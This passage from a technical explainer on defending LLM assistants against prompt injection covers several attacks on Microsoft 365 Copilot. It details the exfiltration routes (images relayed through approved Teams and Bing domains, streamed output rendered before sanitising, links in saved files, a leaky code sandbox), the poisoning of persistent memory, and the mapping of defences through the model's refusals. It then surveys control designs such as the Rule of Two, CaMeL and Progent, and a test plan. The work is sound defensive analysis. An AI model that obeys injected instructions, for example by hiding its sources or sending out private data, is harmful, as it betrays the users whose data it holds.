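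This mistake is easy to make when a filter works on Markdown, because the developer has to think of every way to write the same thing. A converter turns both kinds of image into the same HTML element. The shop's sanitiser runs after its converter and permits no images, so it would remove either kind.

The third check was the content security policy, which limited the employee's browser to loading images from approved domains. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but nearly thirty domains were, most of them Microsoft's own, and the researchers searched them for a service that would forward a request to another server. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an outside site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from the employee. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy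 allowed, and Teams requested a URL on the attacker's server that contained the confidential text.

The browser had enforced the policy correctly, but a Microsoft service made the request that leaked the data. Anyone with access to the product can also read which domains the policy allows, because the browser has to receive the policy to enforce it.

Copilot also normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and the model followed it. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

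Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and according to Ravia, their administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers had been affected.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the missed link format and embedded images from outside email. This removes one source of dangerous links, but the model can also compose a link that was never in the email, so the product still needs a complete check on the answer. They also mention reports of a new option to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. That is much stronger, because an email the model never reads can't redirect it, but it would make an email assistant much less useful.

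The email came from outside the company and asked the model to use information from inside it. Ravia thinks this was a better warning sign than the email's wording. He calls it an "LLM Scope Violation", and his company has built a guardrail to detect it. Willison doesn't think the pattern is new or needs its own name, because a model can't take account of where its tokens came from once they are all in one sequence. But ordinary code can keep track of where text came from. A product could record that an outside email was among the material used for an answer and refuse to load anything from outside for that answer, without having to decide whether the email was malicious.

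### SearchLeak

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's emails, calendars and files. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions as soon as the employee clicked. The attack required one more click than EchoLeak, but the link looked trustworthy because its domain was Microsoft's.

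The output path was again an image. Microsoft had a sensible rule that wrapped the answer in a code block so that the browser would display any markup as text. But the product streamed the answer to the page as the model wrote it, and applied the rule only after the model had finished. Until then, the browser treated the answer as ordinary HTML. When an image element appeared, the browser requested the image immediately, before the sanitiser turned the element into harmless text.

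A test that examined only finished answers would have passed this sanitiser every time. Moderation of streamed answers has the same problem, but a late reaction is more serious in a sanitiser. A moderator that reacts a sentence late may still spare the user the rest of a harmful answer, whereas a single image request can leak a whole security code. Taler advises sanitising text at the moment the page displays it. A product that streams answers would need to hold back each piece until the sanitiser has processed it.

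Deep and colleagues also warn about where a check runs. Swept AI has found live products that keep their prompts in browser code, where the user can edit them. If a product also filtered its answers in the browser, the user could read them before the filter ran.

SearchLeak still had to get past the content security policy, which approved Bing. Bing has a feature that analyses a picture at any address a user supplies, and its servers fetch the picture to do so. The browser therefore contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker. Bing's domain was on the list of approved domains that Ravia had published a year earlier, so the same kind of gap had been publicly visible since EchoLeak.

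Taler recommends checking the list for any domain that fetches URLs on a user's behalf. Such a domain can be unsafe even if its owner is trustworthy, as was also true of the Google domain in the Superhuman attack.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) as critical and fixed it on its own servers. The numerical scores were lower. On the standard ten-point severity scale, Microsoft gave it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

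Taler doesn't say which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed. The attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it. The other two could have remained usable by an attacker who found a substitute for the one Microsoft fixed.

### CoSnitch

Varonis reported another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), in December 2025, but Microsoft didn't fix it until the following August. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click on a link made Copilot run an attacker's prompt, which could send the attacker data from any email account, online storage or calendar the victim had connected to Copilot. The article doesn't name the output path that carried the data, so CoSnitch is weaker evidence about output checks than the other attacks.

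The researchers worked out how to get past Copilot's defences by talking to it. Its refusals included reasons, which gradually revealed how the defences worked. This is another reason not to tell outsiders which check blocked them.

CoSnitch also used a sink that developers could easily overlook, Copilot's permanent memory of the user. When Copilot summarised a web page containing an injection, it could store the attacker's instructions in that memory. The instructions survived a password change because they weren't tied to a login session. Sanitising the displayed summary would not prevent this, so the product needs a separate rule about what may enter the memory, such as requiring the user to approve each entry that comes from a web page.

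Microsoft hasn't explained its fix, but TechRadar guesses that the company told Copilot to stop describing its own guardrails. If that were the whole fix, it would depend on the model following that instruction, which is the kind of defence that failed in Deep and colleagues' test. Microsoft made the change on its servers. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, it disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. All three began like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how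 the data left in each case:

| Output path | What carried the data out | Flaw | Repaired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Bing fetched an outside address when the browser loaded the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Document that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing followed a link in the saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The program contacted an outside server from its sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

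Microsoft's failure to prevent the use of Bing in the first attack is hard to excuse. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, at least six weeks after the disclosure of SearchLeak, which had also used Bing to pass on an image request. The earlier fix evidently stopped that attack but still allowed another to use Bing in the same way. Removing Bing from the approved domains would have been a broader fix, but Copilot may need it to display legitimate pictures. Microsoft could also have stopped Bing from fetching unfamiliar addresses at Copilot's request, or checked the exact address, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

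In the second attack, the model wrote the data into a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Microsoft's own software later processed the file in the background and followed the link, so nobody needed to open the file. Neither a content security policy on Copilot's page nor a filter on the chat reply affects that software. The developer would have needed to treat the saved file as another output, and to check which programs would read it and what they would do with the link.

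The third path used the sandbox in which Copilot can write and run short programs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the sandbox had a documented block on outgoing traffic. The block failed, although this path should have been the easiest to close with a fixed rule. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Deterministic checks can also fail to work as documented, so a team that relies on such a block should test it before release by trying to send traffic through it.

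This was also the quickest repair, taking four to seven weeks from the report, depending on which day Cato sent it. The other two took about 12 to 16 weeks. Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers, and Cato knows of no exploitation. Cato's researchers still concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### What a fixed rule can guarantee

A prompt injection can't change a rule, but it can make the model write something that the rule permits. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first two ReLeak attacks, the model produced an image in an unfamiliar format, a request to an approved domain or a file that no check examined. The rules gave the same result each time for the same text, as they should, but this helped the attacker because any text they wrongly allowed once would be allowed again.

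Retrying an attack therefore doesn't help against a fixed rule the way it can against a detector. A rule that blocks all outside images will block every attempt to load one, provided that its code is correct. If the rule overlooks a path, the only element of chance on that path is whether the model follows the injection.

This makes an attack success rate a poor measure of an output check. The number of output paths without a check is more useful. Suppose the shop's assistant can send text to the employee's screen, to customers by email and to couriers as delivery notes, and the shop sanitises only the screen text and the emails. It could run 15,000 attacks against those two, record no leak, and still not know whether the delivery notes leak.

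The two main kinds of list also leave different gaps. Deep and colleagues' filter listed forbidden text, so anything not on the list got through, including the same secret in other words. The content security policy listed permitted destinations, so the browser blocked all others. This is safer, and in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak the policy stopped direct requests to the attacker's server, but it failed because its entries were too broad. An entry for all of Bing permitted every service Bing runs, although Copilot probably needed only a few. Permitting particular addresses would have left far fewer services for an attacker to search through.

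Limiting where output can be sent doesn't protect a secret from the person using the product, because the reply has to reach that person. In Deep and colleagues' test, the attacker was the user, so a rule could examine only the text itself. In the attacks on Copilot, the attacker was elsewhere and needed a way to receive the data, which was much easier for Microsoft to control. A company that has to prioritise can expect more from blocking outside destinations than from searching replies for secrets, and it can avoid most leaks to users by keeping secrets out of the prompt.

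Fixing a rule can close a gap permanently, unlike retraining a detector. Once a filter recognises both ways of writing an image in Markdown, neither will get past it again. But new features keep creating other ways for data to leave. Faisal observes that this happened when Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code. A rule written for the 2025 version of the product would not have covered a file that Copilot couldn't yet create.

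These cases prove that the gaps existed and that a patient outsider could find them, but they don't show how often output checks fail in general. The four disclosures described six attacks, all on one company's assistants, and came from two research teams whose employers sell security for AI. Researchers also seldom publish their failed attempts to find gaps.

The absence of known exploitation is only partly reassuring. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser made what looked like a routine request to a Microsoft domain, which most companies would have no reason to investigate. Microsoft was much better able to check for abuse because its own servers passed the data on. Its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is therefore stronger evidence than a researcher's report of having seen no abuse.

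## How should a team build and test these layers for one feature?

Detectors miss some attacks and output rules miss some routes, so the shop should assume that an injection will sometimes reach its assistant and that the model will follow it. The team should first limit what the assistant could do in that state, then add checks and test them together, using its own emails and tools. Stricter designs, which control the assistant's actions from outside the model, stop nearly all the attacks in some published tests, but they also prevent most of the useful work on open-ended tasks.

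### Limit the damage first

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. For the shop's assistant, that might be refunding the wrong card or revealing another customer's address in a reply. Even without a detector, the team can make both much harder to cause.

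The system prompt should contain no passwords, keys or discount codes. The assistant doesn't need the key to the payment system, because the shop's code can hold it and add it after the model proposes a refund. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task, stored outside the text the model reads.

The assistant should also have access to only the current customer's records, so every lookup, not just the order query, should take the customer number from the open case. This is the best defence against the kettle email, because the only delivery address in that session is the sender's own.

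Next, the team restricts outgoing connections. The assistant's server only needs to reach the payment and courier systems, so the shop can block everything else. The browser's content security policy similarly limits the page's connections.

Refunds and messages then wait for the employee's confirmation. The shop's own code, not the model, should build the confirmation screen, which should show the exact sum, order and card for a refund, or the full text and recipient for a message. OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. But it points out that if the agent has already read sensitive data, approval before sending doesn't undo that, and the data could still leave by another permitted path. The limit on records therefore matters even if employees read every draft carefully.

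### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can quickly recognise a dangerous design by the three features Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending the data out, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Vendors have usually removed the third, by closing whichever route the data took. The shop's assistant has all three because it reads order records and strangers' emails, and writes replies.

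The trifecta covers only data theft, so it would not warn the shop about an injection that triggers a false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to any action that changes something. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

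If a task needs all three, Meta says that the agent shouldn't work autonomously and that a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The shop can't give up A or B, because support work means reading customers' emails about their orders, so it has to restrict C, and the confirmation screen does this. An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an injection from the web stays in the model's input.

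In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available while no reliable defence existed. He soon had a reservation, recorded in a discussion of that piece. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent without private data can still do harm. For example, an assistant with no access to orders could send hundreds of abusive messages to couriers.

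Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection. It doesn't cover misleading answers, and people may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the harm. A £5 voucher and a £5,000 transfer both count as C, so the shop still has to set limits on amounts.

### The checks in order

With those limits in place, the staff assistant could use these checks:

| Check | Purpose | Response to a flag | If the check is down |
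|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size limits and clean-up | Keep text within what later checks can read | Split the text or reject the file | Stop |
| 2. Input guardrail on emails and order notes | Catch crude injections and record attempts | Cut the passage, show it to the employee, turn off refunds and messages for the case | Proceed, with refunds and messages off |
| 3. Rules on tool calls | Keep lookups within the case, and refunds within the order total and on the original card | Refuse the call | Stop all tool calls |
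| 4. Moderation of the draft | Catch abuse and forbidden content | Hold the draft for editing | Proceed, with a warning to the employee |
| 5. Output sanitiser | Make the reply safe for the page or email | Remove the element | Stop, or show fully escaped plain text |
| 6. Employee's confirmation | Put a separate decision before each refund or message | Cancel the action | Keep the action waiting |
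| 7. Browser policy and network allow-list | Block outgoing requests that earlier checks missed | Block the request and alert the team | Stop all outgoing connections |

A public chat box would also need pre-flight moderation before the first model call, and it should stop if either moderator is down, because no employee reads the answer before the user does.

The last column uses OpenAI's distinction between advisory checks and enforced controls. A detector or moderator is advisory, and OpenAI says such a check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The assistant can therefore draft replies for an hour without its input guardrail, provided it can't send anything or move money, but it can't safely run without the rules on tool calls.

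Stopping the assistant for every outage would be simpler but would cause a lot of downtime. If five checks are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, and any failure stops the assistant, it will be down for about 0.5% of the time, or 3.6 hours a month.

An attacker may also be able to cause an outage. Red Hat lists denial of service among the ways to defeat a guardrail. If the check times out on one email but works on others, the shop should treat the timeout as if the check had flagged that email.

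The table responds to an injection by cutting the passage and keeping the rest of the email. Throwing away the whole text can stop the agent from finishing its task, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentDyn* with a benchmark of 60 simulated tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. With Prompt Guard 2 checking tool results, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks when there were no attacks. Under attack it completed only 20.8%, compared with 55.5% without the detector, because each flag removed information that the task needed.

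### A read-only summariser and an agent that acts

Suppose the shop first releases a feature that only summarises a customer's email for the employee. It needs no refund rules or confirmation screen because the model has no tools to call. Under the Rule of Two, the feature processes untrusted input (A) and has access to private data (B), but it doesn't change state or communicate externally (C). This holds so long as the sanitiser removes images and outside links, which could send data out, and the feature saves nothing to permanent memory.

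If the input guardrail flags a passage in an email, the summariser can cut the passage, show a notice and continue. If the guardrail is down, the summariser can proceed without it. The worst remaining outcome is probably a misleading summary. None of the checks in the table reliably catches one, so the page should show the original email beside the summary.

An agent that settles cases overnight, with no employee present, has all three properties and needs firm limits in place of the confirmation screen. The shop might allow automatic refunds of up to £40, once per order, to the original card only, and no more than 50 a day. Larger refunds would wait until morning. Even if attackers controlled the model completely, they could cost the shop at most £2,000 a day in refunds. If the input guardrail went down, the agent would have to stop making refunds, because nobody would be there to check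 them.

Red Hat describes a further step called type-directed privilege separation. A model with no permissions reads the email and converts it into structured data, and a second model with permissions sees only that data. The first model might return an eight-digit order number and one of four reasons for the refund. Because the data has no field for free text, a paragraph in the email asking for someone else's address can't reach the second model.

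According to Red Hat, this drastically reduced attacks in benchmarks, but the team has to design it for each product, and the agent loses context. If a customer writes that the broken kettle scalded her, the agent may see only "faulty item". The reader can still choose the wrong reason, so the refund rules have to apply to its answers too.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. The planning model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it can't call tools or give the planning model instructions. An interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) makes the tool calls.

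The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. At the shop, an injected email couldn't add a lookup of another customer's record, because the planner wrote the steps before anything read the email. The email could still supply a false card number, but the tag would show that the number came from a stranger, and a policy could block a refund to it.

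*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against rules that specify which tools it may call and with which arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether each change would permit anything the old rules didn't. Progent applies a change automatically if it only narrows the permissions, and otherwise requires approval.

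In the kettle case, the first rules might allow the assistant to read the email and look up the order. Once the assistant finds that the order total is £40, Progent could narrow a refund rule to that sum without anyone's approval. If an injection then caused the rule-writing model to permit lookups of other customers, the solver would detect the wider permission and the shop could refuse it.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks, even though every expansion was approved automatically in the main test. On a second benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written rules reduced it to zero. Progent doesn't address attacks that affect only the agent's text.

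#### What they cost in completed tasks

In its published AgentDojo results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner writes its program before it sees any of them (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

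An independent rerun found a much larger reduction in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But only 1 of 240 attacked runs failed to resist with the checks off, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text had already stopped almost all the attacks. Most of the reduction in task completion came from policies that caught the last few. The test attacks were fixed in advance, though, and the policies might matter more against an attacker who adapts.

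Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, which lets the planner approve some uses of untrusted data before seeing any. Their system completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Checking where the text came from can't detect this fraud, because the honest instruction would have come from the same file. Garby and colleagues also found ways for information to leak past CaMeL's tags.

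Both systems did far worse on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, and some outside text contains instructions that it needs to follow. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack:

| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
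| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% |

CaMeL fixes its program at the start, so it can't add a step that turns out to be necessary. Progent can, but Li and colleagues found that its errors in assigning permissions accumulated over long tasks with many tools until it had blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL's attack success rate was zero, but it also completed no tasks, so that rate doesn't show that it is a useful defence.

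This problem rarely shows up in AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning. That probably also explains why only 6% of Progent's rule changes on the benchmark required approval. A product with more open-ended work could ask its users for approval far more often.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, repeated the AgentDyn comparison in November with GPT-4o-mini. The undefended agent completed 27 of 60 tasks. It completed 3 with Progent, whose rule changes were switched off, and none with CaMeL. With their own defence, the agent completed 28 and the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, so an agent can have a low attack success rate and still be useful. But they found this defence through an automated search guided by AgentDyn's results, so it may not do as well on other tasks.

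Most of the shop's cases are refunds, exchanges, cancellations or late parcels, so its developers can write the permitted tool calls for each by hand and send anything unusual to an employee. This puts the shop in a better position than a general-purpose agent, because its developers don't need a model to write new rules while it reads an untrusted email.

### The first adaptive run against Progent

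Most published results for these systems come from tests with fixed attacks. Detectors also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing action controls against attackers who know the rules, and did a first run on Progent.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the writer of Progent's rules. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, combined with every attack in that suite. One set of attacks was AgentDojo's standard template. The other tried to make the rule-writing model grant permission for the attacker's action. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

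| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

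This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the attacker's request made the agent less likely to carry it out, which would lower the success rate with or without Progent. The attack was also a single template, written by hand with the defence's design in mind. Nobody revised it after seeing it fail, whereas the attackers in the detector tests revised theirs over dozens or hundreds of attempts.

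The banking result rose instead, from 1.9% to 3.7%. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but it is 1.8 points, and the two figures have standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.3. The three repeats can't settle whether the rise is real, because they used the same 24 user tasks. We can't judge Progent's security from the workspace suite, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent.

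The team didn't test CaMeL, a stronger agent or an attack optimised using the model's weights. They also didn't try attacks that reach the goal using only permitted actions, which seem the most relevant to the shop. If the shop's rules allow refunds of up to £40, a thief can take £40 without breaking them. The team's members work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this kind of control, but they state these limits plainly.

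### A test plan for the shop

The shop should test a copy of the whole product, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.

The false-alarm test uses real emails, either with customers' permission or with their details removed. The team sets the guardrail's threshold using one month's emails and tests it on the next month's. Someone reads every flagged email, because a few may be real attacks. If the guardrail wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The team should also count how many cases needed an employee to step in, since one flag can hold up a whole case. The chance that a flagged email is a real attack also depends on how common attacks are.

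To measure a detector's recall, the team places known injections inside the kinds of text the shop handles, such as long complaints, delivery notes and attachments. Some of these injections should be polite requests with no suspicious words. Fifty attacks are enough to identify a bad detector but too few to compare two good ones. If a detector catches 45 of the 50, its true recall on similar attacks could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

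Before the adaptive test, the team should state how many attempts the attacker gets, for example 100 on each of 40 scenarios. The attacker should know the rules and see whatever a real customer would see. A second run can also show the attacker the detector's scores, as a worst case. The team reports the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and counts successful refunds and leaks separately from misleading answers. If the attacker breaks none of the 40, the share of similar scenarios the attacker could break may still be as high as 7%.

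Narisetty and colleagues' protocol also measures completed tasks, extra computation and the frequency of approval requests. That frequency matters because an attacker can target the person who approves. The shop could add obviously wrong test refunds to the queue and count how many its employees approve.

Sanitiser tests have to cover every format the product outputs. For the shop, that means the staff page, HTML and plain-text emails, courier notes, printed labels, exported files and the page where engineers read logs. For each format, the team writes harmless samples of every link, image and markup style it supports, opens the result in the real program and records any network requests. A request to an address outside the allow-list is a failure, even if the finished page looks correct. If the product streams answers, the test has to run while the text is still arriving. The team should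 add each newly discovered way of writing a link, such as the one EchoLeak used, to the test set and keep it there permanently.

The team then repeats the attacks and a set of ordinary cases with one layer removed at a time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Set-up | Attacks that succeed, of 200 | Ordinary cases completed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 2 | 180 |
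| No input guardrail | 4 | 190 |
| No rules on tool calls | 30 | 182 |
| No sanitiser | 17 | 180 |
| No employee confirmation | 9 | 181 |

Here the guardrail stops two attacks but makes ten ordinary cases fail, so the team might raise its threshold or choose a milder response to its flags. Removing the rules on tool calls would be a serious mistake. This method can undervalue overlapping layers. If two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing and both look useless, so the team should also run each layer alone.

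Finally, the team turns off each check in the running copy and makes it time out, to confirm that the product stops or proceeds as designed.

### What to log and when to test again

OpenAI's minimum log records who started the task, which agent performed it, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals or blocks, and what changed. The shop should add each check's score, threshold and outages, along with the versions of the model, system prompt, detector and sanitiser. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a rise in flags came from attackers or from an update.

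The log should show whether a rule blocked an attempt or the action went through, because only completed actions require repairs to customers' accounts. It can store a reference to each email instead of a copy, in line with OpenAI's advice to keep sensitive content to a minimum. Engineers also need separate ways to stop a running task and to cancel its credentials, because a stopped task may leave a working credential with another service, and work already under way may continue after the credential is cancelled.

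Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or system prompt | Fixed and adaptive attacks, ordinary cases, removal of each layer |
| Detector | A new threshold, then false alarms and recall |
| Markdown converter, page component or email template | Every sanitiser test for the formats it affects |
| Tool, data source or permitted domain | The Rule of Two, rules on tool calls, adaptive attacks |

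OpenAI recommends keeping any new action in an outside tool switched off until its owner has reviewed it. An update might let a tool that only reads orders today edit them as well. The provider can also change which model version a general name refers to without the shop doing anything, so the team should request a fixed version where it can and run a small set of attacks and ordinary cases every night.
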